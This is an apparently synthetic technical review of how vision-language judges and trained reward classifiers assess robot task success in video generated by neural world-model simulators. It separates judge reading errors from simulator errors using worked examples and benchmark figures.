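# How success detectors judge generated video: evidence on vision-language judges and reward classifiers applied to neural-simulator frames

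## Success detectors and the three kinds of frames they see

A success detector, or judge, is a model that takes a task description and images or video of an agent, and returns a verdict on whether the agent completed the task. The agent is often a robot arm, but it may also be a character in a simulated house or a program operating a computer. A rollout is one attempt at a task, from start to end. Researchers average the verdicts over many rollouts to get a success rate, which they use to compare policies. A policy is the program, now usually a neural network, that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The verdicts can also serve as a reward, the signal from which a policy learns by trial and error.

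*WorldEval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines the detector as a function that maps images to 0 or 1 and approximates the true success function. For example, the true function is 1 if the apple is on the plate and 0 if it is not, and the detector estimates that value from the images.

Without reward models, engineers write a reward by hand for every task, typically a distance to the target plus a condition such as "the bowl rests on the plate and the gripper is open". *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that replace these handwritten rewards with a reusable model. The methods' outputs are all called "rewards" but mean different things. Some estimate how far along a task is, some rank two attempts, and some predict what the policy can still achieve. A success detector in the narrow sense judges only whether the task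 is done.

### Prompted judges and trained classifiers

A vision-language judge is a general model that reads images and text, and researchers prompt it for a verdict without training it for the task. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) give OpenAI's GPT-4o a sample of frames and the task description, ask whether the robot completes the task, and ask for some reasoning followed by "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". Small choices in the prompt change what counts as success. Because their video has low resolution, they tell the model to ignore the identity of specific objects where necessary, so a robot told to put one item in a basket may pass even if it puts in a different one.

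A reward classifier is a smaller network trained on labelled examples to output the probability of success. *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) describes one for a simulated household. The classifier takes 32 frames spread across the episode. An image network turns each frame into a vector, a learned embedding does the same for the text, and a transformer combines them into a likelihood that the episode succeeded. A cut-off then turns the likelihood into a yes or no.

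The families overlap, since developers can also train a general vision-language model further on labelled attempts. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 ways to check robot behaviour, separates them by the source of supervision. Developers can compare the verdicts of a judge trained on task-specific robot data with real outcomes on the robot it will serve, whereas a judge with only general pretraining has to generalize to new robots and tasks before any such comparison exists. Liang and colleagues note that a trained judge can reject only the kinds of failed ending that its negative examples covered. A classifier trained without examples of wrong-object failures may therefore miss them.

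### Recorded, engine-rendered and generated frames

A judge receives frames from three sources. A recorded frame is taken by a camera in the physical world. An engine-rendered frame is drawn by a conventional simulator or game engine from an explicit state of the scene (which objects exist, where they are, how they are turned). A generated frame is produced by a neural simulator, also called a world model, which is a network that generates the next video frames from earlier frames and the agent's actions, without an explicit scene state.

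When a physics engine runs the simulation, a few lines of code can test whether the bowl's coordinates lie on the plate, so no judge has to look at images. Wan and colleagues call such a test a goal predicate and observe that it works only in simulation, because a physics engine gives an object's exact position while perception estimates it. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks, computes its success rates this way. The method is repeatable and takes little compute, but the predicate checks the final state, and a run can satisfy it exactly and still fail the task its author had in mind.

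Recorded video lacks that list of coordinates, but it shows a physical scene that a person standing beside the robot could have checked. With generated video, there is no bowl to inspect and none of the network's internal numbers is labeled "position of the bowl", so success has to be judged from the images. Quevedo and colleagues name the lack of a reward function as one of the main bottlenecks in using video generation as a simulator, and this is why they use a vision-language model.

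*Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) compares its neural simulator for robots with RoboTwin, a conventional simulator, by running five versions of a policy from the same 200 starting conditions in both. RoboTwin's built-in checker judged success in the RoboTwin trials, and a fine-tuned vision-language model judged it in the generated ones. The two success rates therefore come from different judges as well as different simulators.

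### How a neural simulator produces a rollout

*Learning Interactive Real-World Simulators* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2023) represents the simulator as a probability distribution p(oₜ | hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), where oₜ is the next set of frames, hₜ₋₁ the history of earlier frames and aₜ₋₁ the action. The simulator generates video by sampling from this distribution. Most current systems sample by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Scardecchia and Yang (2026) explain in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* that these systems also tend to work on compressed codes rather than pixels: an encoder shrinks each frame to a code, the network predicts the next code, and a decoder turns that back into a picture.

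A rollout begins with one frame, often a real photograph of the scene. The policy takes in that frame and outputs one or more actions. The simulator uses the frame and the actions to generate a block of new frames and adds them to the history. The policy then acts on the newest generated frame, and the loop repeats until the time limit. Quevedo and colleagues use a sliding window to generate the frames. The network conditions on a fixed number of recent frames and generates one new frame for each action in the block. The window then moves forward by the length of the block.

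A neural simulator loses information about anything that is no longer in its history window. Yang and colleagues give the example of an apple in a drawer, which can vanish when the drawer opens again if the history no longer includes the frames in which the apple went in. A conventional engine would have kept the apple's coordinates in its state.

Errors also build up, as *Clean Forcing* (Wang, Shin et al., 2026) explains. Developers train the network to continue clean video, but in use it must continue its own imperfect output, so a slight smear in one block becomes part of the input for the next. If each of K blocks adds an error of size ε, and that error carries over into all later blocks, the total grows in proportion to K²ε, so a rollout twice as long can accumulate about four times the error. This is usually called drift, and in text-to-video models it can make a scene oversaturated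 and textureless within seconds.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much of this is chance. They gave a model the same partly denoised frames twice, once with a clean history and once with a generated one, and found that about 95% of the difference in its predictions recurred across random seeds. This drift is mostly bias, so averaging over repeated rollouts probably will not cancel it. Tseng, Gu and colleagues (2025) give a robotics example in *Scalable Policy Evaluation with Video World Models*. In a simulator trained only on human demonstrations, the robot's gripper gradually disappears during the rollout. The policy also acts on those damaged frames, so a defect can change the actions as well as the picture.

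### From a rollout to a score or a reward

Scardecchia and Yang run a current version of the whole pipeline on the test suite of Quevedo and colleagues, now known as WorldGym. The suite has 17 robot-arm tasks with ten starting frames each. A policy acts for 40 frames inside the neural simulator, three times from each starting frame, which makes 510 rollouts per policy. The researchers give frames 0, 20 and 40 of each rollout to a vision-language judge, Claude Opus 5.5, which returns 1 for success, 0 for failure, or 0.5 for partial success on tasks whose criteria allow it. They call the judge three times per rollout and keep the most frequent score, or the higher score if there is a tie. They average these scores over all rollouts to get the policy's success rate, then compare it with the rate measured on a physical robot.

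Evaluators can choose most of these settings, and their choice of frames varies a good deal. Three frames per rollout is sparse. *FailBench* (2026), a test of thirteen detectors on robot video, uses 32 evenly spaced frames for models that cannot take video directly. The judge can also be a person. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) generated eight-second rollouts showing four camera views and had people score them.

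For training, the verdict goes back to the policy. Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, let a policy make eight attempts from the same starting frame and instruction, each up to 40 steps long, and GPT-4o gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then scores every attempt against its group:

Aₖ = (rₖ − μ) / σ

Here rₖ is the reward of attempt k, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If the judge passes three of the eight attempts, μ is 0.375 and σ is about 0.52, so each passed attempt gets roughly +1.21 and each failed one roughly −0.72. The update makes the actions in passed attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If all eight verdicts agree, the group carries no information and the algorithm drops it.

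A trained reward model can serve the same function. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, first adapts both the world model and the reward model on trajectories from a conventional simulator, then keeps both fixed while the policy trains.

### Origins

Success judges and simulators were first developed separately. In 2023 Du and colleagues fine-tuned Flamingo, a vision-language model from DeepMind, on human-labelled clips to answer a question about a video: "Did the robot successfully…?" The same year Yang and colleagues presented UniSim, a learned simulator that generated video in response to both language instructions and motor commands. They used it for reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, trained to predict the number of steps left until completion. In 2025 researchers began prompting general-purpose models to judge generated video, without training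 them for the task. Li and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.0 yes-or-no questions about generated robot video, and Quevedo and colleagues did much the same with GPT-4o.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

To test a judge, researchers compare its verdicts with trusted labels. A verdict of success is a true positive if the attempt succeeded and a false positive if it failed. A verdict of failure is a true negative if the attempt failed and a false negative if it succeeded. The counts below are invented, for 100 rollouts of a weak policy.

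| | Verdict: success | Verdict: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeded | 18 true positives | 2 false negatives | 20 |
| Attempt failed | 16 false positives | 64 true negatives | 80 |

Recall is the share of successes that the judge accepts, here 18 of 20, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of failures that it rejects, here 64 of 80, or 0.80. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of judges for computer-use agents, treats low recall as a sign that a judge is too strict and low specificity as a sign that it is too lenient. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, 0.85 in this example.

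Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a similar 0.82. But a judge that always answered "failure" would score 0.80 on the same rollouts. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the level of chance, which is why Du and colleagues and *FailBench* both report the balanced figure. A judge with good balanced accuracy can still give a misleading success rate. The judge in the table passes 34 rollouts when only 20 succeeded, because failures are common and it passes a fifth of them.

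Scardecchia and Yang checked their judge on 48 recorded episodes with human labels. It accepted all 24 successes but also accepted 6 of the 24 failures, which gives a recall of 1.0, a specificity of 0.75 and a balanced accuracy of 0.875. With only 24 failures, a 95% confidence interval for the specificity runs from about 0.55 to 0.88.

These frames were recorded, so the video showed what happened on the robot. A generated video can show a different outcome from the one the real robot would have produced. If the video shows the apple on the plate, but the same actions would have made the real robot drop it, a verdict of success is a true positive measured against the video and a false positive measured against reality. A false-positive rate for generated video is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which of the two it was measured against.

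## Errors of the judge and errors of the simulator

A generated video can differ from reality, so a wrong verdict may come from the judge or from the simulator. Three variables, each equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, help separate these errors. Y is the outcome the actions would have had on the robot or in the researchers' reference environment. F is the outcome a careful person says the generated video shows. V is the judge's verdict.

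A reading error occurs when the judge's verdict, V, differs from the outcome shown in the generated video, F, and a simulation error occurs when F differs from the real outcome, Y. Wan and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey between judging whether the policy succeeded and judging whether the video is faithful. They use "outcome preservation" to mean that the rollout ends in the same success or failure as the real execution would have, so F = Y. Some evaluators merge the two judgments. In GigaWorld-1, one of the systems in the survey, annotators rate success and fidelity on a single four-level scale, so a low rating could reflect either a bad policy or a bad video.

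### Splitting the false-positive rate

People who use a judge to evaluate robots mostly want to know P(V=1 | Y=0), the probability that it passes an attempt that would have failed in reality. Each such attempt appears in the video as either a success or a failure, so the probability splits in two:

P(V=1 | Y=0) = P(V=1 | F=1, Y=0) · P(F=1 | Y=0) + P(V=1 | F=0, Y=0) · P(F=0 | Y=0)

- P(F=1 | Y=0) is the share of real failures that the simulator draws as successes. It is a property of the simulator, and changing the judge does not affect it.
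- P(V=1 | F=1, Y=0) is how often the judge accepts those videos. A judge that reads well accepts nearly all of them.
- P(V=1 | F=0, Y=0) is how often the judge passes a video that shows a failure. This is reading error.
- P(F=0 | Y=0) is the share of real failures that the simulator draws as failures.

In an invented example, 80 attempts would have failed in reality. The simulator renders 10 of them as successes, and the judge accepts 9 of those. The judge also accepts 5% of the other 70, or 3.5 on average. Measured against real outcomes, that makes 12.5 false positives, a rate of 15.6%.

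| | Accepted, video shows success | Accepted, video shows failure | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and simulator as described | 9 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Perfect judge, same simulator | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Same judge, simulator draws every failure as a failure | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Nine of the 12.5 would remain if the judge read the outcome shown in every video correctly. Correct reading would also add one more, making ten, because the original judge misread one video that showed a success and rejected it. That rejection happened to match the real outcome.

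A single measurement of a judge's recall on generated video may be a poor estimate of P(V=1 | F=1, Y=0), because a failure that the simulator renders as a success may look different from a real success rendered correctly. If an object jumps into place, for example, a judge may notice and reject the video. Recall measured on a mixture of the two kinds of video will then be too high for the false successes.

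False negatives split the same way, since a simulator can also draw a real success as a failure.

### Measuring simulation error with people as judges

Having people label the generated videos removes the judge model's reading errors, so the remaining gap is simulation error. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *DreamTrue* with 240 episodes from RoboTwin, whose built-in checker supplied Y. Four policies attempted three two-armed tasks: hitting a block with a hammer, passing a block between hands, and placing a pair of shoes. Each policy started from the same 60 conditions, half with standard textures and half with randomized ones.

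The researchers recorded the policies' actions in RoboTwin and gave them, along with the first observation, to two neural simulators. One was their own, also called DreamTrue, and the other was an earlier system, Ctrl-World. People then decided by majority vote whether each generated video met RoboTwin's success conditions, without knowing which simulator or policy they were watching.

| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
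|---|---|---|
| Failures drawn as successes | 26 of 144 (18%) | 12 of 144 (8%) |
| Successes drawn as failures | 13 of 96 (14%) | 11 of 96 (11%) |
| Mean absolute error in success rate | 12.92 points | 7.08 points |
| Average bias in success rate | +5.42 points | +0.42 points |
| Fitted line | y = 0.919x + 0.087 | y = 1.032x − 0.009 |

In the fitted lines, x is the success rate in RoboTwin and y is the success rate that people judged from the generated videos. Each line is fitted to 24 points, one per combination of policy, task and texture setting. A perfect simulator would give y = x. On Ctrl-World's line, policies that succeed 0%, 50% and 100% of the time in RoboTwin score about 9%, 55% and 100% in the generated videos. The inflation is largest for weak policies, as expected, because only failures can turn into false successes. DreamTrue's line stays within about 2.3 points of y = x throughout.

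The share of failures that the simulator draws as successes is a direct estimate of P(F=1 | Y=0). If episodes are treated as independent, the 95% interval is roughly 13–25% for Ctrl-World and 5–14% for DreamTrue. Even a judge that read every Ctrl-World video perfectly would have passed 18% of the failures. DreamTrue gets 23 of the 240 outcomes wrong, but its average bias is small because the 12 false successes and 11 false failures nearly cancel. The mean error is also coarse, because each of the 24 data points rests on ten episodes, so one wrong outcome can move a data point by 10 percentage points.

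The reference is a conventional simulator, so the result does not measure how far either system departs from a physical robot. People can also misread video. Li and colleagues report no human labels for RoboTwin's own images, so if viewers could not tell whether the hammer had touched the block, their mistakes count as simulation error. Even annotators looking specifically for defects sometimes disagree about generated video. In a separate test, three annotators checked 960 clips, and pairs of them agreed 89.7% of the time on whether a clip had any defects.

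Tseng, Hussein and colleagues (2026) include the missing control in *SC3-Eval* by having annotators score both recorded and generated rollouts. They ran seven policies on a real robot that clears a table, and generated matching rollouts from the same starting conditions. The annotators applied the same criteria to both sets, in random order and without knowing which rollouts were which. If annotators tend to misjudge whether a cup has landed in the bin, they should do so in both sets.

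Errors in this study often made successful attempts look like failures. When the researchers replayed the robot's recorded actions in the neural simulator, only 38% of the real attempts that had met every criterion did so again in the generated video. The figure rose to 53% when the policy chose its actions from the generated frames. The researchers suggest that a policy that sees these frames can partly correct for drift. But the 53% may also reflect the policy taking different actions from the ones it took on the robot, and even two real attempts from the same start can end differently.

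*DreamTrue* varies the simulator and uses human judges. *Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* (2026) also varies the video, but uses GPT-5.4 to judge 256 clips from RoboCasa, a conventional simulator of household tasks. GPT-5.4's verdicts matched RoboCasa's labels for 81.6% of clips when it judged RoboCasa's own video, and for 64.5% and 66.4% when it judged versions generated by two neural simulators. Because the judge was the same, the drop of 15 to 17 points comes from the video. Some generated videos may show the wrong outcome and others may show the right one less clearly, and the paper acknowledges that its score reflects both.

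A second test in the same paper has the same ambiguity, but more extreme. The baseline neural simulator generated videos from 50 action sequences that had succeeded in RoboLab, another conventional simulator, and the judge passed none of them. Either the videos did not show the tasks being completed or the judge failed to recognize that they did, and only human labels could settle which.

### Simulation errors that leave no trace

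Some simulation errors are invisible in the video itself. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Test*, gave 11 video models pairs of nearly identical first frames with opposite futures. In one pair, a box sits just short of the point where it would tip off a table in one frame and just past that point in the other. Among pairs where the judges could read both videos clearly, the models generated the same outcome for both frames in 72% of real-world pairs and 89% of simulated ones. One video in each of these same-outcome pairs must be wrong, even if it looks convincing.

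These were everyday physics scenes with no policy in the loop, so the percentages do not carry over directly to robot rollouts. Still, a judge given only a smooth video of a box staying put cannot detect that the box should have fallen.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the models could draw the correct outcome when the prompt stated it. The best model's share of solved pairs rose from 18.3% to 73.7%, which suggests that much of its error came from choosing the wrong outcome and a smaller part from failing to draw the right one.

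### Three hard cases

An artifact is a visible defect in generated video, such as blur, flicker, a vanishing object or an impossible contact. Artifacts make F harder to define. Two of the cases below come from Tseng and colleagues (2025), who list artifacts separately from the mistakes of their vision-language judge.

**An object appears in the gripper without being grasped.** The simulator draws an eggplant into a robot's gripper, and the arm then lifts it. If success only requires the eggplant to end up off the table, a judge that labels the video a success is correct, and the error is the simulator's. If the instructions also require a proper grasp, the video shows a failure. Evaluators therefore have to decide before labelling whether success depends only on the final state or also on how the robot reached it.

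A judge might also reject the eggplant video because objects do not appear from nowhere. It would probably be right about reality, but under the final-state criterion it would have misreported what the video shows. Luo and colleagues tell their judges to report the event in the video whether or not it is physically realistic, which suits their purpose of catching the simulator's mistakes. An evaluator who only wants to predict the real outcome might prefer a judge that takes physical realism into account.

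*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case in which a policy picks up the right object, the object disappears before placement, and a judge limited to yes or no records a failure. The verdict is correct about the video, since nothing has reached the target, but it is poor evidence about the policy, which might well have placed the object if it had still been there. The rest of the rollout can't settle this, because the policy is now acting on frames in which there is nothing to place.

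Two generated camera views disagree when one shows the gripper holding a can and the other, from the gripper's own camera, shows no can. Because there is no real can to check, a careful person cannot say whether the robot has it without a rule about which view to trust.

### Is there a right verdict for the last two cases?

One option is to score what the video shows. A vanished object then counts as a failed placement, and when camera views conflict, the evaluator specifies which one to use. Every rollout gets a verdict, and anyone can check it by watching the video. However, the simulator's mistakes lower the policy's score.

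Jeon and colleagues use such a rule for camera views. They use the two fixed cameras to judge task progress and the wrist camera only to flag simulator errors. When they also counted the wrist camera toward success, the rank correlation between their scores and a real-world leaderboard fell from 0.970 to 0.862. With only eight policies, that drop amounts to a few changes in rank, but its direction makes sense because the wrist view moves quickly and has more artifacts.

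The other answer is to mark the rollout as undecidable. F then has a third value, and the formula above gains a third term for real failures whose videos have no clear outcome. Luo and colleagues instruct their judges to answer "unclear" in the simulated tasks when objects duplicate, merge, morph or teleport. Two Gemini models given the same prompt and 6,600 videos answered "unclear" for 16.7% and 9.4% of them, so what counts as undecidable evidently depends a good deal on the judge.

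Evaluators must also decide how to treat a rollout labeled "unclear". *The Flip Test* counts it as wrong in its main test, on the grounds that a simulator used for planning must produce a clear outcome. That rule is fair for testing a simulator, but in a test of a policy it again counts the simulator's failure against the policy.

Suppose a policy has 100 rollouts, of which 30 show success, 60 show failure and 10 are undecidable. Its success rate is 30% if the undecidable ones count as failures and 33% if the evaluator drops them. It could be as high as 40% if all ten would have succeeded. Dropping them gives a fair estimate only if they would have succeeded about as often as the rest, which is doubtful. Artifacts often occur when the gripper touches an object, so a policy that never reaches the object will probably produce fewer of them.

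Jeon and colleagues compromise by scoring each rollout from 0 to 5. A rollout gets 3 or 4 if the simulator breaks down after the robot has reached the target object, and 1 if it breaks down during the approach. This gives the policy some credit for what it did before the error. But a policy that handles the object and then fails without any simulator error also gets 4, so one cannot tell from a 4 whether the policy or the simulator failed. The scoring instructions describe the evaluation as unreliable when the target is visible to the fixed cameras but missing from the wrist view during the approach, yet the rollout still enters the average as a 1.

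The network in *SC3-Eval* can also estimate the robot's actions from the generated frames, and the system stops a rollout when these estimates differ too much from the commands.

| Rollouts stopped | Correlation with real success rates, familiar task | Correlation, unfamiliar task |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.956 | 0.853 |
| 2.21% | 0.974 | 0.881 |
| 4.88% | 0.984 | 0.870 |
| 10.22% | 0.941 | 0.902 |

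On the familiar task, stopping a few rollouts helped, but the strictest setting, which stopped a tenth of them, did worse than stopping none. Tseng, Hussein and colleagues infer that this setting mostly cut off rollouts that were going well, turning would-be successes into failures. On the unfamiliar task, where drift was more common, the strictest setting gave the highest correlation. Each correlation rests on only 12 or 9 points, too few to identify the best setting precisely.

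When an object vanishes, failure seems to be the right verdict on the video, although it is weak evidence about the policy. When views disagree, there is no right verdict until someone chooses a rule. The most informative way to compare policies is probably to report the share of undecidable rollouts, along with the success rate when they all count as failures and when they all count as successes. If two policies rank in the same order both times, the treatment of undecidable rollouts did not decide the comparison.

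### Does only the total error matter?

If the judge, simulator and set of tasks are fixed, a team choosing a policy for its robot only needs to know how well V predicts Y. It can compare the scores with some real trials and ignore where the errors came from. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, where they train an auditor to spot generated rollouts whose predicted reward is much higher than the real execution earned.

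But the two parts need different remedies. Without a robot, a developer can reduce reading error with more frames, a clearer success criterion or a better model, and can check the result by having people watch the same generated videos. In the worked example, these remedies would still leave ten false positives.

Reducing simulation error requires changing the simulator, and measuring it requires executing actions on a robot or in a reference environment. Li and colleagues attribute part of the problem to training data dominated by successful demonstrations. For *DreamTrue*, they altered recorded actions so that some would probably fail, generated videos from them, and rewarded the simulator for videos without visible defects. On 160 altered action sequences, the share of videos with implausible interactions fell from 48.12% to 6.25%. They did not run the 240-episode test on their simulator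 without this training, so the training's contribution to the better success rates is unknown.

A small total error can also come from two large errors that cancel. Suppose 20 of 100 attempts would really succeed, and the simulator shows success for those 20 and for 10 of the failures. An overly strict judge accepts two thirds of the 30 videos that show success and none of the others. The estimated success rate is the correct 20%, even though the judge rejected about a third of the real successes and about a third of the attempts it accepted would really fail. With a perfect simulator and the same judge, the estimate would fall to about 13%.

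## What accuracy on real and rendered frames does and does not establish

Researchers often test a judge only on recorded or engine-rendered video, where success labels already exist, and then use it on generated video. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The judge is accurate on recorded or engine-rendered video.
2. Generated video resembles that video.
3. So the judge is accurate on generated video.

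*FailBench* points out that Quevedo and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 0.89 for GPT-4o on recorded robot video and then applied it to generated rollouts. Scardecchia and Yang likewise tested Claude Opus 5.5 on recorded video before applying it to generated video, and Sharma and colleagues train policies on a vision-language model's verdicts about generated video. In 2023, Du and colleagues had already written that success detectors needed more study, including of the effects of false positives and false negatives, before anyone used them as reward models.

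### How accurate judges are on recorded video

*FailBench*, from September 2026, is a broad test of whether judges are accurate on video not made by a neural simulator. It collects 2,197 robot attempts from 14 public sources, 12 recorded and 2 engine-rendered, and keeps each source's success labels. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally, and people staged or constructed most of the rest. It tests 13 detectors: six general vision-language models, two models trained for general robot work, and five models fine-tuned to detect failures. The table gives balanced accuracy for seven of them, with every source weighted equally.

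| Detector | Type | Recorded | Engine-rendered | All sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | general | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | general | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | general | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | general | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Guardian | failure detector | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| RoboReward-8B | failure detector | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| RoboFAC-7B | failure detector | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

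Even the best detector gets roughly one verdict in four wrong on average, and accuracy varies widely between sources. Gemini 3 Flash scores 0.90 on one source and 0.60 on two others. Judges do well when they can tell the outcome from which object moved, but perform close to chance when it depends on whether two parts made contact. On a set of assembly tasks where contact decides the outcome, no detector scores above 0.60.

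GPT-4o scores between 0.54 and 0.85 on these sources, below the 0.89 that Quevedo and colleagues measured. The two studies used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a high score on one source is weak evidence of how well GPT-4o will do on another.

Fine-tuning makes this worse. All five failure detectors score below the general models from which their developers built them. Guardian scores 0.85 on a source that its own developers made, the highest of any detector there, but averages only about 0.60 on the eleven sources they did not make. (RoboFAC-7B does badly even on its own developers' data, at 0.53, because it answers "failure" to almost everything.)

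Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, measured the same effect on a single judge. RoboJev is a vision-language model fine-tuned on about 52,600 robot episodes. Its input is ten frames from the main camera, plus the last frame from any other cameras. Chen compared it with its base model on the same inputs.

| Balanced accuracy | SO-101 robot arm, 268 held-out episodes | Unseen labs and robots, 459 episodes |
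|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| Same model before robot training | 88.1% | 79.4% |

RoboJev's accuracy drops 17 points on unseen labs and robots. The same model before fine-tuning drops almost 9, so about half of RoboJev's drop probably comes from harder episodes. The rest comes from losing the benefit of fine-tuning, which added 7 points on the familiar arm and none elsewhere.

RoboJev's probabilities also become less reliable on the unseen domains. The average gap between predicted probability and actual success rate grows from 0.032 on the SO-101 arm to 0.148 on those domains. This matters to developers who use a probability cut-off to accept rollouts. *VLAW* (2026), which alternates between improving a robot policy and a world model, found its judge's yes-or-no answers too optimistic. It therefore accepted a trajectory only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8,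 which reduced false positives on 40 hand-labelled trajectories. If calibration shifts this much between laboratories, a cut-off chosen on one kind of video needs to be checked on another.

These accuracy figures also leave out many unclear cases. One person labelled 200 community videos for Chen and found 65 too ambiguous to call a success or a failure. RoboJev's 93.3% accuracy on that set covers only the other 135. *FailBench* reports inspecting about a quarter of its benchmark and replacing any attempt whose label was wrong or ambiguous. This makes the benchmark cleaner, but a team scoring generated rollouts has to decide how to handle unclear cases.

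*FailBench* reports that judges tend to label an attempt a success when the evidence is ambiguous, and that more reasoning did not remove this bias. That finding comes from reading the reasoning of one model, Gemma-4-31B-it, so other judges may behave differently.

### Whether generated video is similar enough

*FailBench* gives some support to the transfer argument. The 13 detectors rank almost identically on its recorded and engine-rendered sources (rank correlation 0.95), and the rendered ones are only about 1.3 points easier on average. Judges can apparently handle artificial textures and lighting. But there are only two rendered sources, and the best judge differs between them. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking beats Gemini 3 Flash by 0.79 to 0.72 on one and loses by 0.71 to 0.82 on the other. Scores also vary less between detectors on rendered video, so a judge chosen there may be weaker on a real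 robot.

A bigger problem is that none of the 14 sources is a neural simulator. In generated video, a carrot can vanish or turn into something else between frames, even if each frame looks more like camera footage than an engine-rendered one does. Rendering engines don't produce such errors, so good performance on their frames shows that a detector tolerates an artificial look, but not that it can cope with objects that vanish or change.

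The usual measures of image similarity do not settle this either. Quevedo and colleagues ran their simulator on the actions from recorded videos and compared its output with the originals pixel by pixel. People also judged whether each of 128 generated videos from one robot looked the same as the original. They judged every video with a mean squared error below 0.02 to look the same, but the overall correlation between that error and their judgments was only about 0.40. Two other measures of image similarity had similar correlations (0.39 and 0.42).

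Averaging error over the whole frame gives almost no weight to the details that decide success. According to *FailBench*, only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is seated or a gripper is closed. Quevedo and colleagues' simulator draws frames of 256 by 256, or 65,536 pixels. If it gets 50 of those pixels completely wrong, the mean squared error rises by less than 0.001 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, but the correct verdict may change from failure to success.

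Judges depend on such small regions. *FailBench* cropped the video to the area that decides the outcome, which raised Gemini 3 Flash's average from 0.773 to 0.797 overall and from 0.69 to 0.80 on one rendered source. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong.

Generated video also seems to be least accurate in those regions. Quevedo and colleagues found that their simulator followed the robot's arm well but rendered objects poorly. In their failure examples, an orange disappears, one object changes into another, and a stove turns red before the gripper turns it on. They suggest that the training data has far fewer frames of contact with objects than of ordinary arm movement. Success usually depends on the objects, so a video can look right in most of its pixels and still be hard to judge.

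### The WorldGym study

Quevedo and colleagues first called their method World-model-based Policy Evaluation (WPE). They trained a neural simulator on recordings from nine kinds of robot and on video from LIBERO, the conventional simulator. Some of the LIBERO video showed OpenVLA, an openly released robot policy they later evaluated, controlling the robot.

The study tested GPT-4o as the judge on videos with known outcomes. The recorded videos came from RT-1, a dataset of real robot attempts, and the rendered videos came from LIBERO-Object, one of the four LIBERO task sets the study used.

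| | LIBERO-Object (rendered) | RT-1 (recorded) |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 95% | 81% |
| Failures accepted (false positives) | 0% | 3% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.975 | 0.89 |

The researchers stress the low false-positive rate because false positives make a policy look better than it is. On this evidence, GPT-4o was, if anything, strict about what it counted as success.

Even for rendered video, the test covers only one of the four task sets. With an earlier prompt that included only the first and last frames, GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.59 on LIBERO-Spatial and 0.83 on LIBERO-Goal, so results can differ a lot between sets. The researchers write that accuracy improved significantly once they passed in the entire video. However, Scardecchia and Yang report that WorldGym's released code gives the judge only frames 0, 20 and 40. If the validation used more frames, its results describe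 a judge with more information than the one in the code.

With the discarded prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy on generated video averages 0.76 across the four task sets, against 0.69 on LIBERO's own video. This is the paper's most direct evidence that GPT-4o's accuracy carries over to generated video. But the paper gives no source for the labels on the generated videos, and it does not repeat the comparison using the final prompt.

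Quevedo and colleagues then ran OpenVLA in both simulators, with 32 rollouts for each task set. LIBERO's built-in checker gave the true success rate, and GPT-4o judged the generated videos. To see how the method handled unfamiliar behaviour, they also added random noise of three sizes to OpenVLA's actions and pooled the results over all tasks. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the smallest judge error that would explain each gap if the generated videos had shown success at exactly the true rate.

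| Policy | True success rate | Estimate from generated video | Judge error needed if the simulator had the right success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 0.91 | 0.69 | rejects 24% of successes |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 0.72 | 0.56 | rejects 22% of successes |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 0.56 | 0.28 | rejects 50% of successes |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Long | 0.47 | 0.16 | rejects 66% of successes |
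| OpenVLA with noise 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 | accepts 45% of failures |
| OpenVLA with noise 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.28 | accepts 23% of failures |
| OpenVLA with noise 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.12 | accepts 12% of failures |

The method underestimates OpenVLA's success rate on all four task sets and overestimates it for all three noisy versions. It keeps the order within each group, as Quevedo and colleagues note, but not between the groups. Without noise, OpenVLA averages 67% in LIBERO and 42% in the generated videos. With the smallest amount of noise, its true success rate is 9%, but the method scores it at 50%. The standard error on that score is 15 points, so the reversed order could be chance, but the scores still don't show the true 58-point gap between the two policies.

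### Why the gaps cannot be assigned to the judge or the simulator

Quevedo and colleagues compare GPT-4o's verdicts on generated videos with LIBERO's outcomes, but nobody recorded what the videos showed. The gaps could therefore come from GPT-4o misreading the videos, from errors in the simulation, or from both. They suggest that their simulator tends to hallucinate success when the actions are unlike those in its training data, which is plausible and may well be the main cause.

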